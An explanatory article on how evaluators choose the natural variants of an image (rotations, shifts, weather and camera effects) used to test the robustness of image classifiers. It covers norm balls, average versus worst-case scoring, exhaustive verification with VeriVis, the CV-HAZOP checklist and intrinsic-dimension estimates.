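# Choosing which natural variants of an image to use in robustness tests

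## What natural variants are and how they test a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird", "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers tune these values on labelled pictures until the program's answers mostly match the labels. They then run the program on a test set, which contains labelled pictures that were not used for tuning. The program's standard accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. For example, CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark with ten classes, has 10,000 test pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so a standard accuracy of 90 percent means 9,000 correct labels.

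Standard accuracy measures how often a classifier is right on test pictures exactly as they were taken. In use, the same objects turn up a little rotated, off-centre, darker, blurred or behind rain, even without an attacker. A natural variant, or neighbour, of a picture is an altered version that could arise in this way and should still get the same answer. A picture's natural neighbourhood is the set of all its natural variants.

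*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) gives an example of a classifier failing on rotated images. A ResNet, a common type of neural network, correctly labelled an upright photograph of a bird but labelled three tilted copies "airplane", "cat" and "dog". It labelled a second bird photograph from the same test set "bird" at all the same angles. Standard accuracy counts both upright photographs as correct, so it misses this difference in local robustness, which is how the classifier behaves around one particular image. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts this with global robustness, which describes behaviour over the whole range of inputs and which evaluators usually estimate by averaging local results over many images.

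The ResNet in this example was small even by the standards of 2020, so its mistakes don't show how often a current model fails. But newer models still have the same weakness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from two widely used families, OpenAI's CLIP (2021) and Meta's DINOv2 (2023), under nine everyday changes such as JPEG compression, fog and altered brightness. They found the models generally not robust. A blur that imitates frosted glass cut one classifier's accuracy by 9.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), every network tested lost accuracy roughly linearly as the image's rotation grew from 0 to 20 degrees.

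### The norm ball and the natural neighbourhood

Before anyone can score a classifier around an image, they have to decide which other images count as being around it. Research on deliberate attacks has mostly used the norm ball, which contains every image whose pixel values differ from the original by no more than a fixed distance. To a computer, a 32-by-32 colour picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. With those numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, the ball around an image $x$ is

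$$B(x) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \gamma \,\}$$

Here $x'$ is any other image of the same size, $\gamma$ is the radius, and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm, a rule for measuring how large a difference is, where $p$ specifies which norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes the three usual ones: $L_0$ counts the values that differ, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest single difference. Whichever norm the evaluator picks, a computer can check whether an image is in the ball by subtracting one image from the other and comparing the size of the difference with $\gamma$.

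There is no comparable exact definition of an image's natural neighbourhood. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) defines the set of variants only informally, as the examples that people consider equivalent to the image, and remarks that real-world sets are often "virtually impossible to write down" as equations. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) explains that an exact definition of "visually similar" would have to capture human perception in a formula, and that researchers largely settled on the norm ball as a convention because nobody could write such a formula.

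A natural variant also has to keep the correct answer of the original image, a property known as label preservation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which is about attackers, distinguishes indistinguishable changes, which a person cannot detect, from content-preserving changes, which may be obvious as long as the picture still shows the same thing. Natural variants only have to preserve content. For example, a photograph of a bird tilted by 20 degrees looks different from the upright original, but anybody can see that it shows the same bird.

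Evaluators tend to assume, without checking, that a variant keeps the label of the original image. Zhong and colleagues score each rotated or shifted copy against the original's label and note that this is standard in the literature. The assumption seems safe for moderate tilts of a bird, but it cannot hold for every image and every angle, because a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9.

Keeping an altered image inside a norm ball does not guarantee that its label stays the same either. Sharif and colleagues changed about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, choosing the changes to mislead people as well as networks. The $L_0$ distance was small, comparable to what earlier attack papers had allowed. People asked to identify the altered digits were right only about 3% of the time.

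### Why a small shift is a large change in pixels

The ball also leaves out images that plainly belong, and this opposite failure matters more for natural variants. If a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. By all three measures the two pictures are as far apart as two pictures can be, yet a person sees the same stripes. Shifting a photograph has a less extreme effect through the same mechanism. Pixel values change little in a patch of even sky but a lot along edges, where dark values land on bright ones. Researchers who build measures of image similarity have long known about this, and *E-LPIPS* (2019) cites the one-pixel shift as the classic case in which pixel distance jumps although the images look the same.

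The distance between an image and its natural variant can be very large. Sharif and colleagues measured it for two 32-by-32 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that Engstrom's team had slightly rotated and shifted. The altered copies look much like the originals to a person, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed in each, the $L_2$ distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the largest single difference was at least 0.87 out of 1. Widening the ball would not solve the problem, because an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.87 around the horse would also contain a blank grey square. No value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The ball would therefore include images that are not of a horse, and a classifier should not give them all the same label.

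A good score on a norm ball therefore doesn't show whether the classifier would label the tilted bird correctly. To test that, evaluators build a proxy neighbourhood, a smaller set of variants that they can generate and control, and test the classifier on it instead of on the natural neighbourhood.

### Averages and worst cases

Once there is a set of variants, there are two basic ways to score a classifier on it. Write $f$ for the classifier, so that $f(x)$ is the label it returns for image $x$, and $y$ for the correct label. Let $N(x)$ be the neighbourhood, meaning whichever set of variants the evaluator has settled on, with the original included. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$ equals 1 if the classifier labels the variant $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not. The average robustness at $x$ is then

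$$R_{\text{avg}}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim w(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y] \,\big]$$

and the worst-case robustness is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x, y) = \min_{x' \in N(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$$

The variation weights $w(\cdot \mid x)$ are a probability distribution over $N(x)$ that gives how often each variant occurs. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the long-run share of correct answers when variants occur with those frequencies. The minimum uses no weights and is 1 if the classifier labels every variant correctly and 0 if it fails on any. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define equivalent quantities for the norm ball, but both apply to any set of variants.

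Suppose the neighbourhood of the first bird contains only the upright photograph and the three tilted copies. With equal weights, its average robustness is 0.25, because the classifier labels only the upright photograph correctly. Now suppose the camera hangs fairly level, so that the bird appears upright seven times in ten and at each of the three tilts one time in ten. The average rises to 0.7, although the classifier is the same. The worst case is 0 under both sets of weights. With a larger sample of rotations and small shifts, Zhong's team got 0.49 for this bird. The second bird scores 1 on all these measures.

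To score a whole test set, evaluators average over its images. The mean worst-case score is the share of images with no misclassified variant. It can never exceed the average robustness on the same variants, because the minimum of a set of numbers is never above their mean. The gap between the two varies. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop of 1,000 ImageNet images by a few pixels, as if the camera had turned very slightly, and checked whether a classifier built on DINOv2 changed its labels. With shifts of one pixel, a random shift left the label unchanged 97.60% of the time, and no allowed shift changed the label for 93.45% of the images. With shifts of nine pixels, the two figures were 95.87% and 84.16%. At that size, about one image in six had at least one allowed shift that changed its label, although the average alone would make the shifts seem almost harmless.

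To compute their scores, Shifman and Weiss compare the label of a shifted image with the classifier's own label for the unshifted one, whereas the formulas above use the correct label $y$. A classifier that labels a bird "airplane" at every position would therefore get a perfect score for consistency despite always being wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call agreement with the classifier's own label "perturbation robustness" and agreement with the correct label "corruption robustness". Many other papers use "robustness" for both.

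Researchers disagree over whether the worst-case or the average score deserves more attention. Zhao argues that the worst case suits security, where an attacker will look for the one variant that fails, and that for a system in ordinary use it is enough to keep the share of failures below an acceptable level. Natural variants involve no attacker, which is a reason to prefer the average. But the average is reliable only if its weights are accurate, and Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators rarely know them in practice. The worst-case score does not require estimating how often each variant occurs, such as how often birds appear at a slant.

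### The evaluator's five choices

The formulas leave the choice of $N(x)$ and $w$ to the evaluator, so a robustness figure depends on those choices as well as on the classifier. Different choices can turn a good figure into a poor one for the same classifier. Anyone who relies on such a figure, or compares two of them, needs to know what the evaluator chose.

1. The transformation family is a set of image changes that one rule produces with adjustable parameters, such as rotation by an angle. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, give an idea of how much depends on it. Their ResNet-18, which sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes, had a standard accuracy of 90.68%. Its average robustness was 40.20% under motion blur, 62.84% and 76.83% under two changes of brightness, and 77.03% under changes of colour saturation.

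2. The range sets how far each parameter may go, for instance 5 degrees of tilt or 30. A wider range can only lower the worst-case score or leave it where it was, since every old variant is still in the set. The average can move either way, because the added variants may be easier than the ones already there.

3. The weights say how often each variant counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition calls for weights that approximate real-world frequency. Their ImageNet-C benchmark nevertheless gives the same weight to each of its 15 types of corruption, snow and JPEG compression alike, which is simple and reproducible but matches no particular camera or climate.

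4. An angle can take infinitely many values, so the evaluator needs a method for picking the variants to run, either by sampling the range or by searching it for failures. Even simple sampling schemes differ. When Liu and colleagues measured how far JPEG compression spreads a CLIP model's outputs, five evenly spaced quality settings came close to the final value, while randomly drawn settings needed about 20.

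5. The summary turns all the individual results into the published number. Besides the average and the worst case there are measures in between, such as the mean loss over the worst few percent of variants. Some evaluators publish several side by side. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, list standard accuracy, average robustness and worst-case robustness separately for 229 models, all tested on norm balls, and the rankings do not coincide. Training against worst-case changes generally raised both robustness scores and lowered standard accuracy. Methods aimed at the average kept standard accuracy high and gave up some worst-case robustness.

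## Why the natural variants of an image cannot be listed

Three obstacles prevent an evaluator from listing the natural variants of a photograph. Angles, brightness and distance vary continuously, so there is always another value between any two. Many causes act on a picture at once, and their combinations multiply. Nobody has a test for whether a given image is a natural variant. Careful counting can deal with a single continuous angle, and faster computers help somewhat with combinations, but neither helps decide which images are natural variants.

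### Infinitely many angles, finitely many images

An image has a finite number of natural variants, because image files normally record each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 of these values, which allow $256^{3072}$ different pictures, or about $10^{7398}$. The natural variants of a bird photograph of that size are among them. Zhong and colleagues write that an image can have an infinite number of neighbours, because the parameters that produce them, such as the angle of a rotation, are continuous. There are infinitely many angles, but they can produce only a finite number of different pictures.

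The number of possible images grows quickly with resolution. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, puts it at about $10^{739811}$ for greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels. Nearly all of these images look like television static. Ruderman (1994) describes the images people see every day as a very sparse subset of all possible images, and notes that anyone can check this by generating random images on a computer. The total is therefore only an upper limit on the number of natural variants, and one transformation family can produce far fewer.

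### How VeriVis covers every angle

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a program that uses this fact to test a classifier on every distinct image that a transformation can make from a given picture.

If the origin is at the centre of the picture, the pixel one step to the right has the coordinates (1, 0). Rotating the picture by the angle $c$ moves this pixel to $(\cos c, \sin c)$. Pixels must have whole-number coordinates, so the program rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number. Below 30 degrees the pixel stays at (1, 0), because $\sin c$ is less than 0.5. At 30 degrees it moves to (1, 1), and just past 60 degrees, where $\cos c$ drops below 0.5, it moves to (0, 1). All the angles between 30 and 60 degrees put this pixel in the same place.

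Pixels farther from the centre travel along longer arcs and jump more often. VeriVis calculates the angles at which each pixel jumps and merges them into one sorted list. Between two neighbouring angles on the list no pixel moves, so all the angles in that gap give the same image and form one class. The program then needs to test only one representative of each class. Pei's team calls the representatives critical parameter values. Formally, they are a list $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_n$ such that

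$$T(x; c) = T(x; c_i) \ \text{ or } \ T(x; c) = T(x; c_{i+1}) \quad \text{whenever } c_i < c < c_{i+1}$$

where $T(x; c)$ is the image that results from applying the transformation to $x$ with parameter $c$. If the classifier gives the right answer on all $n$ images, it gives the right answer at every one of the infinitely many angles in the range.

For rotations between -2 and 2 degrees, the list has at most 8,370 angles for a 100-by-100 image, 95,496 for a 224-by-224 image and 225,552 for a 299-by-299 image. (The paper's introduction gives 95,496 for the 299-by-299 size, which does not match its detailed counts.) This maximum grows roughly with the cube of the image's width, because the number of pixels grows with the square of the width and each pixel travels farther in a wider image.

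Other transformations need from a few images to a quarter of a million. The table gives the maximum for a 224-by-224 picture and the average number of those images on which MobileNet, a small network from 2017, changed its label. The averages come from ten photographs per transformation.

| Transformation | Range | Images to test | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 3 directions | 3 | 1.4 |
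| Brightness | -100 to 100 levels | 200 | 23.2 |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels each way | 400 | 61 |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 times | 32,512 | 5,207.6 |
| Rotation | -2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 11,459.3 |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 times | 244,036 | 1,239.7 |

Pei's team also ran MobileNet on all 100,000 pictures of an ImageNet test set, using four transformations that produce only three or four variants each. They counted a picture as verified if no variant changed the network's label. The share of verified pictures was 28.5% for median smoothing (a mild blur), 34.6% for erosion (which spreads dark areas), 31% for dilation (which spreads bright areas) and 32.8% for reflection. The paper's summary reports the average, 31.7%, which does not cover rotation. MobileNet's accuracy on the unaltered pictures was 70.7%, so for many of the pictures it labelled correctly, at least one of the three or four variants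 changed the label. These percentages are for a network that is now nine years old, but the counts of angles apply to any classifier because they depend only on the size of the image and the rounding rule.

VeriVis's guarantee also depends on that rounding rule, under which each pixel moves to the nearest position and keeps its value. Many image programs instead interpolate, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Even a tiny turn then changes the weights, so pixel values can change at many angles where the rounding rule would leave them the same. The set of images is still finite, but it is larger and depends on the content of the picture. A real camera follows neither rule. When it tilts, its sensor collects the light afresh, so the new photograph is not a rearrangement of the old one's pixel values. VeriVis can therefore cover all rotations of an image file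 under its rounding rule, but not the photographs that a tilted camera would take.

### Many causes at once

The most systematic attempt to list the many causes other than rotation is CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong in computer vision, which Zendel's team published in 2015. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a method engineers in the process industries have used since the 1970s. A group of experts combines each parameter of a plant, such as the pressure in a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", then works out what each combination would mean and what harm it could do.

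Zendel's team applied the method to the path that light takes from its source to the computer. They divided the path into seven parts: light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. These parts have 52 parameters in total, which makes 884 combinations with the 17 guide words. For example, combining "more" with the intensity of a light source gives overexposure. Combining "as well as" with the aperture gives reflections between the lenses. These can add an outline of the aperture to the picture, which a program may mistake for an object. Some combinations meant nothing and others had several meanings, so the team ended up with 947 entries.

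Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year on the analysis, and in the original paper the list is "not considered final". The checklist had grown by over 50% since 2015, to 1,470 entries, when Hu, Salay and colleagues used it in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). There is no obvious point at which it would be complete. Two warnings in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) apply to a study of everything that can happen to a photograph: HAZOP results may be questionable when a study's boundary is too vast or poorly defined, and success depends greatly on the analysts.

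Hu's team kept the 954 entries that describe a safety risk and that a change to a single image can represent, dropping those about the algorithm, the number of observers and the passage of time. They then looked for software to produce these changes and found 50 different transformations in two widely used collections. Of these, 45 matched the safety-related entries, and 31 of those could also be varied continuously. Several of the 31 matched the same entry, and keeping one per entry left eight, which is a respectable number for a robustness test but small compared with 954. The eight are contrast, brightness, two kinds of colour change, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression and random noise.

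Test sets of real photographs leave gaps too. Zendel's team asked six experts which of the original entries matter for stereo vision, where a program estimates distances from two cameras, and they judged 289 relevant. The most varied of three popular test sets, with 194 image pairs from road traffic, contained 76 of these. Many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor were missing from all three sets.

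Even a complete checklist would list causes rather than images. The entry "more light" covers every degree of brightness, and causes can occur together. The 954 entries form 454,581 pairs, although some pairs contain causes that exclude each other. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) notes that trying to cover the CV-HAZOP risks systematically leads to a combinatorial explosion.

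A small example shows how fast the numbers grow. Suppose an evaluator tries five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, a grid of the kind that people use to search for failures. That makes $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ variants per picture, which a computer can run in seconds. Now add ten more factors with only five levels each: brightness, contrast, colour cast, focus, motion blur, sensor noise, fog, rain, distance and compression. The count becomes

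$$775 \times 5^{10} = 7{,}568{,}359{,}375$$

or about 7.6 billion variants of one picture. The laptop that Pei's team used needed 5.9 milliseconds per image for VGG-19, a large network of the time, and would take 1.4 years. A machine a hundred times faster would finish in about five days, but would still need some 140 years for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. One more factor would multiply all these times by five. And five levels of fog are a coarse sample of fog. With VeriVis's exact counts, three transformations are enough to reach the same size, since 95,496 rotations, 400 shifts and 200 levels of brightness also multiply to about 7.6 billion.

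Testing each factor separately would keep the number of variants from multiplying, but it would miss failures, because a classifier may correctly label a dark picture and a blurred one but mislabel a picture that is both. When Pei's team combined blur, brightness and shifts, they found more label changes than they got by multiplying the numbers for the individual transformations.

### The intrinsic dimension of image sets

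The count would be smaller if most of these causes overlapped and a few numbers could describe all the differences between natural images. The number of variables needed to describe a set of data is called its intrinsic dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it at 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each picture consists of 150,528 values.

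Their method uses the distances between pictures. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so the speed at which an image gains neighbours as the distance increases reveals $d$. If $r_j$ is the distance from image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour in the data set, the estimate at $x$ is

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

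where $k$ is the number of neighbours that the researcher chooses to include. Pope's team combined the estimates from many images into one figure for each data set. The formula assumes that the data are spread evenly around each image, which may not be true of photographs. As a check, the team generated dog pictures with a neural network that had only ten free inputs, and the estimates came out at around ten.

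Later estimates differ widely. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (*A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, 2024) estimated about 130 for MNIST, at least ten times Pope's figure, using diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. They argue that methods based on neighbours underestimate the dimension of images, but found that their own results depend strongly on the type of network. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, 2025) compared both approaches on artificial data whose dimension is known. On a set with 128 dimensions, two common neighbour methods were off by 78 to 85, while a diffusion-based method was off by less than 5. On a strongly curved set with 32 dimensions, the neighbour methods did better. They were off by 3 to 5, while diffusion-based estimates were off by 4 to 29.

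Estimates of a set of images' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which they vary, depend on the method used and on how the images were prepared. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 698 pictures of a sculpted face that varied in only three ways, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), one estimate for ImageNet's koala pictures rose from 24.9 to 72.2 after the images' contrast was normalised.

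Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Yeats's team generated pictures of cats with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and measured them in the compressed form that the model works with, which has 16,384 dimensions. The pictures seemed to vary in most of these dimensions at a fine scale, but in none of them at a coarse scale. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) found that local dimensionality also varies significantly with the content of the image.

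Even the lowest of these estimates gives too many variants to list. Five levels for each of 26 variables, Pope's smallest estimate for ImageNet, give $5^{26}$ combinations, or about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$. The estimates also do not show what the variables are or how far each can change before the picture shows something else. They describe a whole collection of images, in which one direction may lead from a bird to the same bird in shade and another to a different bird. Pope's team was mainly interested in why networks can learn from a limited number of pictures, which low intrinsic dimension may help to explain.

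### A set that is too large and a set that nobody has defined

With enough computing power, an evaluator could run all 7.6 billion variants, because the grid specifies each of them. The natural neighbourhood has no such exact specification, which is a different problem from being too large, as a comparison with the norm ball shows. If each value in a 32-by-32 colour picture can change by up to 8 levels out of 255, it has up to 17 settings, and the ball contains up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$. No computer will ever run through them all, but a computer can immediately check whether any given image is in the ball. Because the boundary is exact, a mathematical proof can also cover the whole ball without checking each image.

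Nobody has defined the natural neighbourhood in this way. Zendel's team would like to sort images into classes and test one representative of each, much as VeriVis does with angles, but they ask how anyone could mathematically describe all the images that show a tree. The same difficulty affects both conditions that a natural variant has to meet. First, it has to deserve the same answer as the original, but there is no particular density of fog at which a bird disappears, and people looking at the same picture will disagree about whether it has. The boundary also depends on the list of labels, since a blurred sparrow may still be recognisable as a bird but impossible to tell from a finch. Second, the variant has to be one that could arise without an attacker, which depends on where the camera is, since snow is ordinary in Norway but would be very strange inside a warehouse.

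CV-HAZOP does not settle these questions, because its entries describe deviations but don't specify how strong a deviation must be before the image no longer has a correct label. One of its examples for the guide word "no" is a surface that reflects no light, and a picture of such a surface may have no correct label.

Automatic measures of image quality can only partly replace a membership test. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compared 13 such measures with labels of whether test images from an industrial application were valid. The best measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the labels. The mean squared difference between pixels, which is close to the distances that define norm balls, had a correlation of only -0.23. This is negative, as expected, because a larger difference should make an image less likely to be valid, but it is weak. Hu's team asked about 2,000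 people to recognise altered pictures and used their answers to set limits for each transformation. These limits are workable for the eight transformations they studied, but don't cover the rest of the checklist or combinations.

### What an average needs

The worst-case score is hard to establish for a large set of images, because showing by testing alone that a classifier never fails on the set requires running it on every distinct image. A quicker search can find a failure, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. When Pei's team changed the brightness of pictures, the exhaustive test found up to 64.8 times as many label changes as a search guided by the network's gradients. The team accepts that many larger spaces can only be checked probabilistically.

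Estimating an average does not require a complete list. A poll of 1,000 people drawn at random is about as accurate for a country of 80 million as for one of 5 million. Similarly, the sampling error of an average over variants depends on how many the evaluator draws and hardly at all on how many exist. For the 7.6 billion variants in the grid, a computer can pick a random level for each factor, make the picture and run the classifier. A few hundred such draws give a useful estimate. The size of the natural neighbourhood therefore would not prevent anyone from estimating average robustness. Estimating it is difficult because the evaluator lacks three other things.

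- **A sampler**, which is a procedure that returns a random natural variant of a given photograph. Turning the file by a random angle is easy. Showing the same bird from one metre further left requires parts of the scene that the photograph does not contain, and convincing rain requires wet feathers and a different light. Pei's team imitated fog by laying a single fog pattern over the picture and blurring it to different degrees. They could test every degree of blur, but all their fog came from that one pattern.

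- **Agreed weights.** Hu's team define their requirements in terms of a probability distribution over the strength of each change, which they take as given. Somebody has to supply it. Separate frequencies for rain and for darkness are not enough, because rain often comes with a dark sky. For ten factors with five levels each, a full set of weights would consist of nearly 9.8 million frequencies, and they would differ between a doorbell camera and a car.

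- **A membership test**, to discard draws that no longer show the original content. Suppose that one variant in twenty is so foggy that nobody could find the bird. A classifier that gets every recognisable variant right and answers something else for the foggy ones will score 0.95 instead of 1. The damage to the worst-case score is greater, because a single invalid variant that the classifier labels differently takes it from 1 to 0.

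For rotations and shifts, an evaluator can choose how to sample and weight the variants. A random number generator draws the angle and distance from a chosen range, and every value in that range counts equally. The range also determines which images are in the tested set, but the evaluator still has to assume that the original label is correct for each one.

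## How rotation and translation generate test variants

To make one variant, the evaluator picks an angle for the rotation and a horizontal and vertical shift for the translation, which moves every pixel the same distance in the same direction. A short program then calculates where each pixel goes, handles positions that fall between pixels, and fills the parts of the frame that the moved picture no longer covers. The choice of fill alone can change measured robustness by almost 20 percentage points.

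### From three numbers to a new picture

Engstrom and colleagues write the movement as a formula. With the point (0, 0) at the centre of the picture, the pixel at $(u, v)$ moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = R \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

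where $\theta$ is the angle and $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ are the shifts in pixels. The matrix $R$ turns the point around the centre, and the added vector then shifts it. Take the pixel at (10, 0), an angle of 30 degrees and shifts of 3 and -3. Since $\cos 30° \approx 0.866$ and $\sin 30° = 0.5$, the rotation takes the pixel to (8.66, 5.00) and the shift takes it on to (11.66, 2.00). The order matters. A program that shifted first and rotated afterwards would put the same pixel at (12.76, 3.90), so two evaluators can use the same three numbers and still test different pictures.

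There is no pixel at (11.66, 2.00). VeriVis, the program that covers every angle, would round the position to (12, 2). Engstrom's team use bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest old values. Programs usually interpolate backwards, starting from each pixel of the new picture and finding the point in the old picture that would land on it. For the new pixel at (12, 2), undoing the shift gives (9, 5), and turning back by 30 degrees gives (10.29, -0.17). The new value is 59% of the old value at (10, 0), plus 24% of that at (11, 0), 12% of that at (10, -1) and 5% of that at (11, -1). Working backwards gives every new pixel exactly one value, while working forwards with rounding can give some pixels two values and others none.

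Near the edges, the backward calculation often points outside the original picture, where there are no pixels to average. Engstrom's team fill the resulting gaps with black. Turning a square picture by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of the frame empty, in four triangular corners, and pushes an equal share of the original out of view. Shifting a 32-by-32 picture by three pixels in both directions leaves 183 of its 1,024 pixels (18%) empty and pushes as many out of view.

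### How the family became standard

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, set out to measure how far one has to transform a picture before a classifier changes its answer. They considered shifts, rotations and changes of size, alone and combined. Their score for a picture $I$ and a classifier $f$ is

$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\|I\|} \quad \text{subject to } f(I_\tau) \ne f(I)$$

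where $\tau$ is a transformation, $I_\tau$ is the transformed picture, $e$ is the transformation that changes nothing, and $d$ measures how far $\tau$ is from $e$. Dividing by $\|I\|$, the overall size of the pixel values, makes scores comparable between pictures.

Fawzi and Frossard measure the distance $d$ by changing the picture gradually from the original to the transformed version and adding up the small differences along the way. The distance is the length of the shortest such path. They use this measure because degrees and pixels have no common unit, and comparing the pixel values of the two pictures directly does not work either. Once a white shape on a black background has moved far enough not to overlap its old position, the difference in pixel values is the same whether the shape has moved slightly further or has also turned halfway round. Their program searches outwards from the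 original on a grid with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale until the label changes.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance (giving the same answer for transformed pictures). On MNIST, a small neural network and a classifier built from fixed mathematical filters had error rates of 0.7% and 0.8%, but their invariance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network only cut the error from 25.0% to 22.7%, but raised the invariance score strongly. When a picture's score was average or lower, people could hardly see the change that altered the three-layer network's answer.

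*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) kept the smallest-transformation measure and added one based on how often random transformations of a given size cause an error, with 50% as the threshold.

In the same year, Engstrom's team, whose conference paper appeared in 2019, replaced the path lengths with fixed limits in degrees and pixels, which they considered easier to interpret, and left out changes of size. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the picture's width in each direction. The shift limit is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 28 and 32 pixels wide, and 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. For an exhaustive search they used the grid mentioned earlier, with five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. With both ends of each range included, neighbouring angles are 2 degrees apart and neighbouring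 shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small pictures.

Zhong and colleagues used these limits in 2020, but only for small images. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in CIFAR-10, SVHN (32-by-32 photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing). They drew variants at random within the limits and averaged the results instead of searching a grid.

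### The reasons for choosing rotations and translations

Both teams chose this family partly because it has few parameters. Engstrom's team note that three parameters allow an exhaustive search, unlike a norm ball with thousands of independent values. The computation required by Fawzi and Frossard's method grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but they considered up to six manageable. Limiting computation is therefore a good reason to keep the family small, but it only weakly justifies leaving out changes of size, which people see whenever they step closer to something. Using five sizes would increase the grid from 775 variants to 3,875.

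Zhong's team also argue that simple transformations with adjustable parameters make it easier to explore a classifier's behaviour systematically. The evaluator can set the angle exactly and repeat the test on any classifier, but other properties of the image change along with the angle. As the angle increases from 0 to 30 degrees, the black corners grow from nothing to 15% of the frame, the original image loses an equal area at its edges, and interpolation blurs what remains. If accuracy falls over this range, the angle may be only part of the cause.

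Rotations and shifts can occur without an attacker, which is the best argument for including shifts in particular. Engstrom's team point out that real objects are not always centred. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show that benchmark pictures underrepresent this variation. They marked the eyes of the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet and found that almost all the pictures were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Other categories had similar biases. A doorbell camera will capture many off-centre dogs, and accuracy on the unaltered test pictures is a poor guide to how well its classifier will recognise them. It is less clear how far a camera is likely to tilt, which is a question for setting the range of rotations.

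Using the same family also allows comparison with earlier work, but only if the rest of the procedure matches. Zhong's team trained their CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with random shifts of up to 2 pixels, which is common practice for that dataset, and used no shifts for the other two datasets. A test with shifts of up to 3 pixels therefore used mostly shifts that the CIFAR-10 networks had been trained on and the others had not. Even within one paper, the numbers may not match. Engstrom's main results give the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the grid as 2.80%, but the paper's comparison of border fills gives 8.08% for what should be the same test.

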